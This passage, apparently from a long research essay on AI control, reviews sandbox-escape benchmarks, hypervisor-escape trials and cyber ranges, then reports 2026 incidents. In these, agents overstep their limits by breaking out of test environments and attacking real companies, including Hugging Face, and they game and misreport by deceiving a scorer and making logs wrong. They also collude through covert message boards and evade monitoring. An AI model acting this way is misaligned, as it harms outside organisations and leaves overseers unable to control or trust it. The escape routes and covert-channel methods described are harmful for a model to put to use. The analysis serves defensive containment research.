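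There is a strong case for adapting the systems that companies already use for people. Cloud providers built them to keep apart customers who don't trust each other, and many attackers have already tried to break them. A rewritten component loses that history of testing. A machine-checked proof could make up for some of the loss, since checking it doesn't require trusting whoever wrote the code. So far, though, this has worked only for small components such as seL4.

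Shlegeris gives four reasons why companies might abandon the old systems anyway:

- AI workers may need a different way of working. In his scenario there are about 10,000 times as many coders as before, but only seven times as much computing power, so each has roughly a thousandth of what a coder had. (He calls these numbers sloppy.) Keeping every worker on a separate virtual machine would become an expensive luxury, and the company might put many agents on one server, perhaps under one account.
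- New hardware needs new code. Some recent network equipment lets its users program it, so companies may have to write security-critical software for products that are not yet mature.
- Rewriting old code could make it faster. Shlegeris guesses that most of the gains in training efficiency lie in parts that don't affect security, though some low-level network settings do.
- The company may want better security. It might distrust commercial software that could contain flaws known to its adversaries, or leave its cloud provider in order to build a better-guarded data centre quickly.

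The first reason seems the most worrying, because it can apply even if nobody decides to let AIs write security software. The company only has to stop using a protection that has become too expensive. If many agents share an account, people can no longer tell from the log which agent did what, and controlling what the agents tell each other becomes much harder. Sharing processors and memory also reopens the side channels that separation was meant to close. The fourth reason is easier to resist, since a company that wants safer code can have people write or review it and accept the delay.

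Shlegeris says he is quite unsure how this will turn out. He consulted infrastructure engineers at AI companies, but most had not thought about a workforce of this kind. He does not consider even the optimistic case safe, because agents with a researcher's permissions might still start unmonitored copies or corrupt the training data for the next model.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

The human cases show which defences to copy and which mistakes to avoid, but they can't be used to estimate P(infrastructure fails). A failure rate is the number of insiders who succeed divided by the number who try, and nobody knows either number. The 3,000 incidents in the CERT collection could look the same whether investigators caught half of about 6,000 incidents or 1% of 300,000.

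Even a reliable rate for human insiders would describe the wrong kind of attacker. The House Intelligence Committee found that none of Snowden's methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills, and the CIA's thief faced hardly any defences. Neither case shows what would happen if the defences worked as intended and the insider understood them better than the people who built them. Shlegeris thinks that even Amazon's cloud, whose security he considers pretty good, would probably not withstand vastly superhuman AIs that spent the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of human work on breaking it. No record of human insiders could confirm or refute that judgment. Better evidence would have to come from testing models against systems that someone has seriously tried to secure.

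## Controlled tests of whether models can break out

Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark for container escape, in March 2026. They deliberately weakened each container to find out which kinds of weakness a model can exploit, so the benchmark does not test escape from well-secured systems.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox inside a sandbox: the model issues commands in a container, which runs inside a virtual machine. The researchers put a secret string in a file on the virtual machine, out of the container's reach, and count a run as a success only if the model submits exactly that string. A model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine, which is meant to have no known flaws. The researchers tell the model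 that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which flaw they planted.

Of the 18 tasks, four have a flaw in the orchestration layer, eight in the runtime and six in the kernel. A security expert graded each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need to complete it. Two more experts graded the tasks independently, and the three experts' grades for any task were at most two apart. In the original trial, nine models each had five runs at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

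| Grade | Tasks | Estimated time for a specialist | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of runs |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | None |

The two models had an overall success rate of about half. The easiest tasks mostly involve overly permissive settings. Many runs cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which flaw was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, which suggests that it often failed to find flaws it could have exploited. GPT-5 gained little from the same hint.

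Stronger models came out within two months of publication, and Marchand and colleagues tested them with up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 runs, GPT-5.4 Pro in 60, Claude Opus 4.6 in 59 and GPT-5.5 in 58. The later models reached 100% on the easy tasks. Mythos Preview also solved every task at grades 4 and 5 at least once.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its runs, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5 (49% by another count in the same paper). The paper overstates the improvement by comparing Opus 4.5's success rate per run with the share of tasks Mythos Preview solved at least once in five attempts, which was 100%. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens, which by the logarithmic rule would have helped Opus 4.5 too. Some of the gain therefore comes from the larger token budget rather than greater skill, but these figures don't show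 how much.

Most of the later failures were crashes. In 68 of the four models' 107 failed runs, including all 14 of Mythos Preview's, the model crashed its own sandbox and could do nothing further. Mythos Preview is therefore probably better at finding a way out than its 84% success rate suggests, but a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent.

The benchmark omits much that a developer would want to know. The researchers ran the containers without monitoring and excluded attacks on the hypervisor, side-channel attacks and attempts to persuade staff. Every planted flaw was public, so a model could have learned about it in training. According to AISI, every breakout in the original trial used an already disclosed flaw. The institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

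### An ordinary virtual machine

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that a container alone is generally not a strong enough boundary and that a hypervisor is the bare minimum. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits tested a hypervisor with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, as described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. The target was a virtual machine running on QEMU and Linux's built-in hypervisor, the kind the researcher would normally use as a sandbox. The agent had to read a file on the host.

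The trial had three rounds, and the researcher updated the host after each escape:

1. On the original host, the agent used a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote its own. The host froze before the agent got the file.
2. After the researcher had installed every update that Debian 12 (an older version of Linux) offered, the agent combined two flaws. Both had fixes, but Debian had not shipped them, and nobody had recorded one of the two as a security problem.
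3. The researcher then built the latest QEMU from source, with only the features the machine needed. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped with a combination of four flaws, three of them zero-days.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but a stricter count would be two because the first attempt ended in a crash. The researcher was sure that further revision would have made it work. The company concludes that nobody can now assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

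The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a hypervisor designed to expose as little code as possible. It only managed to freeze the machine, using flaws already fixed in newer kernels. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker a substantially harder target but says the agent might have succeeded with more time.

This was one researcher's trial on one machine, using a model instructed to escape. The set-up also favoured the agent. It ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, so it survived the crashes it caused, and the researcher restarted the host each time. An agent confined inside would have lost its session at the first crash, which might also have alerted someone. The host's protections against Spectre-type attacks were switched off. The agent noticed this and tried to read the host's memory through hardware flaws, but the method was too unreliable to use. Its successful escapes relied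 on software.

Two other tests used current software with no planted flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host, and that it also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that success on the easy challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the medium ones from 15% to 30%.

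### Attacks on simulated networks

An agent that has left its sandbox will often be on the developer's internal network, where it still has to reach something valuable. AISI measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI describes as small and weakly defended. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and about three of ten on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. This is a secondary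 account, and its figures are marked as unconfirmed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The NCSC helped review the design. The range has no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists defences including separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for it, and had to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research part.

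GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

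During the test, nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, and the models' own safeguards were off. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that uses virtualization to protect credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also notes that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

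The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal services that they should have been able to reach only after taking over an outer machine. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside, but give less evidence about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The inside position is more relevant to AI control because a developer's agents start there anyway.

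### Ability and inclination

In all of these tests, the model was instructed to escape or attack, so they measure whether it can do so but don't measure how often it would try without being asked.

A low score in such a test can also reflect unwillingness to do the task. GPT-5.2 scored 27% on SandboxEscapeBench, while the older GPT-5 scored 50%. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its tokens ran out. In nearly half of its runs, it said that it could not or would not continue, often because it had no proof of authorization. It refused openly, so the researchers could discount the score. A model that reduced its effort without saying so would be harder to detect.

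Other tests give a model an ordinary task and record whether it breaks the rules. AISI says a model cheats when it reaches its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Such behaviour need not be hostile. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases.

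In September 2026 AISI reported on a simulation designed to look for more serious violations. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra received difficult security tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models invented the result of every command, so Astra could not reach any real systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an attack on software outside its task, tampering with code that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

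These percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's ability as well as its inclination to attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

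AISI thinks the main weakness of this test is that the model may have noticed the simulation and changed its behavior. The error could go either way, since a model might behave better when it suspects a test or take more liberties when it believes that nothing is real. Outside simulations, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs on the live internet in July.

A developer needs both quantities, because

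P(escape) = P(model tries) × P(escape | model tries).

The 12.6% from one test and the 84% from another should not be combined here, because they come from different models and tasks, and because a model may try mainly when it sees a good chance of success. A reliable estimate would require measuring both inclination and ability for the same model in the environment where it will work. If the developer has no trustworthy estimate of inclination, the cautious choice is to set P(model tries) to 1, as AI control assumes, and rely on the tests of ability.

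### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a developer runs such a test n times and the model never escapes. Let p be the probability of an escape in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. This rule gives the figure in the previous section, where 3,000 clean runs put the rate below 1 in 1,000.

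Published clean results involve far fewer runs. A single failed attempt, like the one against Firecracker, gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate, which is almost no information. These bounds use the exact formula because 3/n is accurate only for larger n. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 failed all five runs at each of the hardest benchmark tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on any one task. Pooling the five tasks at grades 4 and 5 gives 25 failures and a bound of 11% on the average success rate, but one task could be much easier than the others.

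The number of test runs needed depends on how much the developer uses the model. After n clean test runs, the expected number of escapes over N deployment runs is at most 3N/n, so showing that it is below one takes three times as many test runs as deployment runs. A company that starts a million agent runs a day would need three million clean test runs to rule out an average of more than one escape a day. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those test runs would cost about $500 million. The company would need about 58N clean test runs to show that the chance of any escape in N deployment runs is below 5%.

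The bound holds only for the model, set-up and effort that the developer tested. Marchand and colleagues warn that seeing no successes at a given token budget does not rule out a flaw, because success on a single flaw need not rise smoothly with the budget. The set-up includes what is publicly known. In the first round of the Trail of Bits trial, the agent exploited a flaw that had been public for only a few weeks, so a test that found no way out a month earlier would have gone out of date without any change to the machine. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy would have been a misleading guide to its successor's.

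OpenAI made a similar concession about its own alignment tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider this absence alongside the model's awareness of being evaluated and the limits of monitoring.

### Routes that nobody modelled

More test runs don't help if a stronger model would use an escape route that neither the human red team nor the models used for testing can find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success at a task proves a model has an ability, so evaluations give lower bounds on what it can do, and that their results extend statistically only to tasks drawn from the same set. The results therefore don't extend to escape routes that nobody has imagined.

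Some of these tests had weaknesses that the researchers had not anticipated. While building SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers discovered that models had found four unintended ways out. Two used default login details in the virtual machine, the layer meant to contain escaped models. AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC all worked on Zero Energy but missed the router error. The Trail of Bits researcher had never heard of the small networking library whose flaws contributed to two of the escapes. In April, AISI also placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, with countermeasures to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

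People know about these routes because the models used them and left a record. A model that found a route and saved it for later would leave no sign of it in the record. None of the results above shows a model withholding an escape route, so the possibility rests on reasoning about a misaligned model's goals. But a model that recognizes a test has an obvious opportunity to hide what it finds, and testers can't easily distinguish this from a model finding no route.

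One of the three main replies is to use the most capable models as red teams, so that the search isn't limited by human imagination. In July, for example, AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their research platform for wrong settings. In the last round of the Trail of Bits trial, the agent found at least six flaws that had no fix, which the defenders could then report. A developer has advantages over a confined model because the developer can give its red team the source code, the configuration and as much time as it can spare, then fix what the red team finds.

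This works only if flaws become scarce faster than models get better at finding them. In the trial, each round of updates made the escape harder, but flaws remained after three rounds. Two independent searches allow a rough estimate of how many remain. If one finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the total is about 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, of which 30 are still undiscovered. But this calculation assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Both searches will tend to find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Using two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, would inflate the overlap further.

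The red-team model might also withhold flaws it finds. A developer can check for this by planting flaws and counting how many the model reports, though the model may recognize the planted flaws and report only those. Using models from different developers makes it less likely that all of them will omit the same flaw.

Another reply is to leave a safety margin by testing under conditions that favour the attacker more than deployment does. Evaluators can switch off the model's safeguards, give it hints, raise its token budget far above normal, or start it inside the network. If the model still fails, the deployed system should be more than secure enough to hold it. But it is hard to know how large the margin is. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next model solved it in every completed run, so there was no intermediate success rate to serve as a warning. AISI's prediction of how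 long the range would last was also wrong. A margin is therefore more convincing for a model the developer has tested than for its successor, which needs new tests before it gets the same access.

The third reply is to reduce the **attack surface**, meaning the code and connections that an attacker can reach. Unlike the other two, this doesn't depend on finding the flaw first, because removing a component also removes its unknown flaws. In the Trail of Bits trial, the agent found a serious memory flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine ran without a display. The agent also found a usable flaw in a printing service, but an access control system on the host blocked that route. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving each task a fresh environment, so that agents have less time to develop a long attack.

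A sandbox always has to leave some code that an agent could attack. Firecracker, for example, still depends on the Linux kernel, and the agent could crash the machine through it. Shrinking the attack surface also makes an agent less useful, since it can do less work without a network connection or a package service. It is hard to say how much protection a developer gets in return, because few people have measured it. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control designs on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench could support part of such a comparison if someone ran it with the same models and token budgets on an ordinary container, a virtual machine and a minimal hypervisor, though it would need new tasks for the last two.

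## Incidents in 2026 in which models left their test environments

In 2026, agents being tested or trained at several AI companies acted on outside systems without permission. Nobody had told them to leave their test environments, so these cases are evidence about the agents' inclinations as well as their abilities. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw and capture a secret string, the "flag".

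### From a missing file to a breach

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to fetch the files through the package service, and accidentally left a file of its own there. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a different file, deliberately left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file it needed. The next day more agents found such notes and began to write their own.

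OpenAI had assumed that isolating runs kept them separate. The containers could not access each other, but all of them could write to the same service with the same credential. The agents could therefore exchange messages through that service, a storage channel in Lampson's terms, without exploiting a flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, which disproved a second assumption, that agents could use the service only to get packages. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

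On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. The next day a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alert. The responders traced the scan to the test and recognized that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The monitoring worked and the diagnosis was largely right, but OpenAI's defences also depended on someone stopping the run in response to an alert.

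That decision is easier to understand in a cybersecurity test, where attacks are expected. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, explains that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate attacks in its simulations. A responder can therefore learn little from an alert without knowing what the test permits.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the package service unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized account and code that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw they had found. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, assuming that blocking the known flaw had restored the boundary. Within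 about a day agents reached the internet again, and later on 8 July they set up a new message board.

The research model behind most of this activity was being trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that during one of the model's training runs, it probed its surroundings more and more often because doing so was sometimes rewarded. A hole in a training sandbox can therefore cause harm even after engineers close it, because the model may have learned to look for others.

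On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which the network filter did not cover.

The next day an agent found 14 working login tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrative control in several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

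Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the breach began, and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's systems rather than Hugging Face's. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response, and the companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

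### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

Some of the best information about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

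Impossible tasks explain much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

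OpenAI describes the attack as a search for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Keeping the solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but agents that want to understand a scorer might still attack any organization that could hold information about it.

The agents also cooperated more readily than human insiders usually do. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% soon joined it, although they recognized that it was out of scope and unethical. Most were copies of one model, so their readiness to join fits the earlier concern about shared dispositions.

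In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the recorded command or result did not match what the machine had done. Every instance they found was a small and obvious test, but agents had shared the technique on the board. OpenAI's assurance that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors read seems too broad, because the logs were wrong about what the commands did in these cases, even if they correctly recorded what each model wrote and read back.

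This investigation has its own weaknesses. OpenAI set its dates and could remove non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important beyond what they note. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material because no person could have read it in the time available. The model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.

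### How OpenAI contained the agents

On 20 July, as part of OpenAI's first measures, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 package-service repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere. It also required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a lightweight virtual machine, at first blocked all outgoing connections from those workloads, and eventually removed the package service from that environment.

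By 23 July the company believed that it had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and it locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model involved and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. As far as the published account shows, nobody had hidden this version, but the company still took six more days to find it. Finding a copy that a model had started in secret would probably take longer.

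### The other cases

The table lists the other main cases. "Left open" means the agent could reach the internet without breaking anything.

| When | Model | Intended boundary | Broken or left open? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, and from April | Four Anthropic models | Irregular's simulations, with no internet | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, from old records |
| May | Google's Gemini | An Irregular test | Left open by mistake | Not stated; Google knew by July |
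| May to June | OpenAI models in training | Web access for research tasks | Open on purpose, then misused | A wiki moderator |
| Public from July or August | OpenAI and Meta models | Irregular's simulations, with no internet | Left open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI; not stated for Meta |
| 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's simulated networks | Open on purpose, then misused | AISI's security monitoring |
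| September | An OpenAI model in training | OpenAI's network filter | Left open by a wrong DNS setting | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, that found unauthorized access to three organizations. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. The models got into the outside systems with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

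The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized in all four runs that the system was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed the package. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

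In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular's engineers invented a company for the exercise without realizing that its name matched a real domain. According to TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, only a naming convention separated the simulated target from the real one, with no access control to enforce the difference. OpenAI (2026) describes one of its own models exploiting a real website after the same kind of coincidence. In CNN coverage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson said the company's Muse Spark had exploited another company's systems in a similar manner.

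Some of these incidents share a cause and should not be counted as independent failures. Irregular attributes every disclosure that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue, which arose from a single test scenario. This statement may not cover Google's cases, because they became public only in September. Gemini got into three companies' systems, in one case by guessing passwords and in the others with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the fault lies in the evaluation supply chain. That is a fair description of the cases in which several developers relied on one contractor's network settings.

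AISI's case had a different cause. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could use it for. In the most serious of the 19 unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the activity within about an hour of its alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and the institute does not call the incident an escape.

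Agents in separate runs communicated in this case too. One left public messages on the software site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Any public website that accepts text can carry messages between agents, so these agents could communicate without an internal package service to write to.

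In one of the further examples Willison collects, OpenAI's agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on web research tasks. A moderator of one wiki started deleting the messages in June, according to SiliconANGLE, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. To keep runs separate, an organization that gives its agents web access therefore has to control what they can publish as well as isolate their containers.

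### Working out a base rate

Anthropic's review gives both a number of incidents and a number of runs, so it is tempting to calculate a rate. If the same rate held over 10 million runs, the expected number of incidents would be

10,000,000 × 3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 213.

The three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs instead gives about 426 per 10 million. Chance alone makes the estimate of the incident rate rough. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 44 to 622 incidents per 10 million runs.

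The incidents were not independent, because one contractor's mistake caused all of them. If Irregular's simulations are now properly closed, the next 10 million runs might produce no incident of this kind, but another wrong setting could just as easily expose thousands of runs at once. An average of 213 could describe a company that has small incidents steadily or one that has none for a long time and then a disaster.

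The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be 0.08 per 10 million. By contrast, 10 of AISI's 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, which would be about 820,000 per 10 million.

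These figures differ by a factor of about ten million because they measure different things. Leaving aside cases in which a model breaks the boundary, the rate for a given set of runs is

P(incident) = P(internet is open) × P(model acts on a real system | internet is open).

At AISI the internet was always open, so 10 in 122, or 8%, is an estimate of the last term for that task. Anthropic's wider search included many ordinary tests and training records in which a model had no reason to attack anything. Claude could have obtained internet access in all of the original 141,006 runs, but Anthropic has not said how many had an open connection. BTW Media warns against quoting the result as a general failure rate because the runs also differ in model, test, settings and date.

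The rate of harmful actions differed widely between models. At AISI, the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run out of 35 (3%), which leaves nine runs out of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5. When Anthropic recreated a faulty test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

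The failure rate also depends on whether one counts incidents or agents. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, but it involved about 700 agents out of some tens of thousands. Even if OpenAI had launched 100,000, that would be 0.7% of them, more than 160 times the share of runs in Anthropic's first review. When agents share information, the number of incidents is a better basis for estimating P(infrastructure fails), because hundreds of agents can use what one discovers.

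### Misconfiguration or skill?

Known practices would probably have prevented most of these incidents. At Irregular, nobody had checked that the machines were offline, and trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the mistake. AISI had decided to allow internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. OpenAI's September incident depended on an incorrect DNS setting. None of these three incidents required an agent to find a new flaw in the boundary.

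Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but has since revised that judgement. When its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and that the company relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. It still holds that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents required both a model's bad disposition and a contractor's bad settings.

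The OpenAI case is the main evidence for the other view, that the models were more skilled than the threat model assumed. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI repaired the service, as a competent security team normally would, but the agents got around the repair in about a day. The Trail of Bits trial also supports this view, because its agent escaped from a fully updated virtual machine.

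However, OpenAI also made ordinary mistakes. Many workloads shared a credential, staff let a run continue after an alert, and the tests resumed before anyone had dealt with the message board. One of the machines that agents took over on 19 July had a flaw that was already public. The measures OpenAI imposed on 20 July were familiar, and agents could not have left through the package service if the company had already removed it. The case also does not demonstrate superhuman skill. According to Willison, Hugging Face's engineers thought that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed.

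Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Letting containers install software through an internal mirror is normal practice, and safer than connecting them directly to the internet. This design was reasonable as long as the programs inside could not find new flaws in the mirror. Once they could, it gave them a way out, although nobody had configured it wrongly by the standards of a year earlier. Irregular expects more cases like this. It believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own today, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

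The bound on risk in the first section covers both causes, because a forgotten setting and an unknown flaw both count towards P(infrastructure fails). The cause does affect what a developer should do next, because checks can find wrong settings but not unknown flaws. The two causes also reinforce each other, since a more skilled agent can escape through a smaller mistake. OpenAI warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

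### Why the public record is a poor sample

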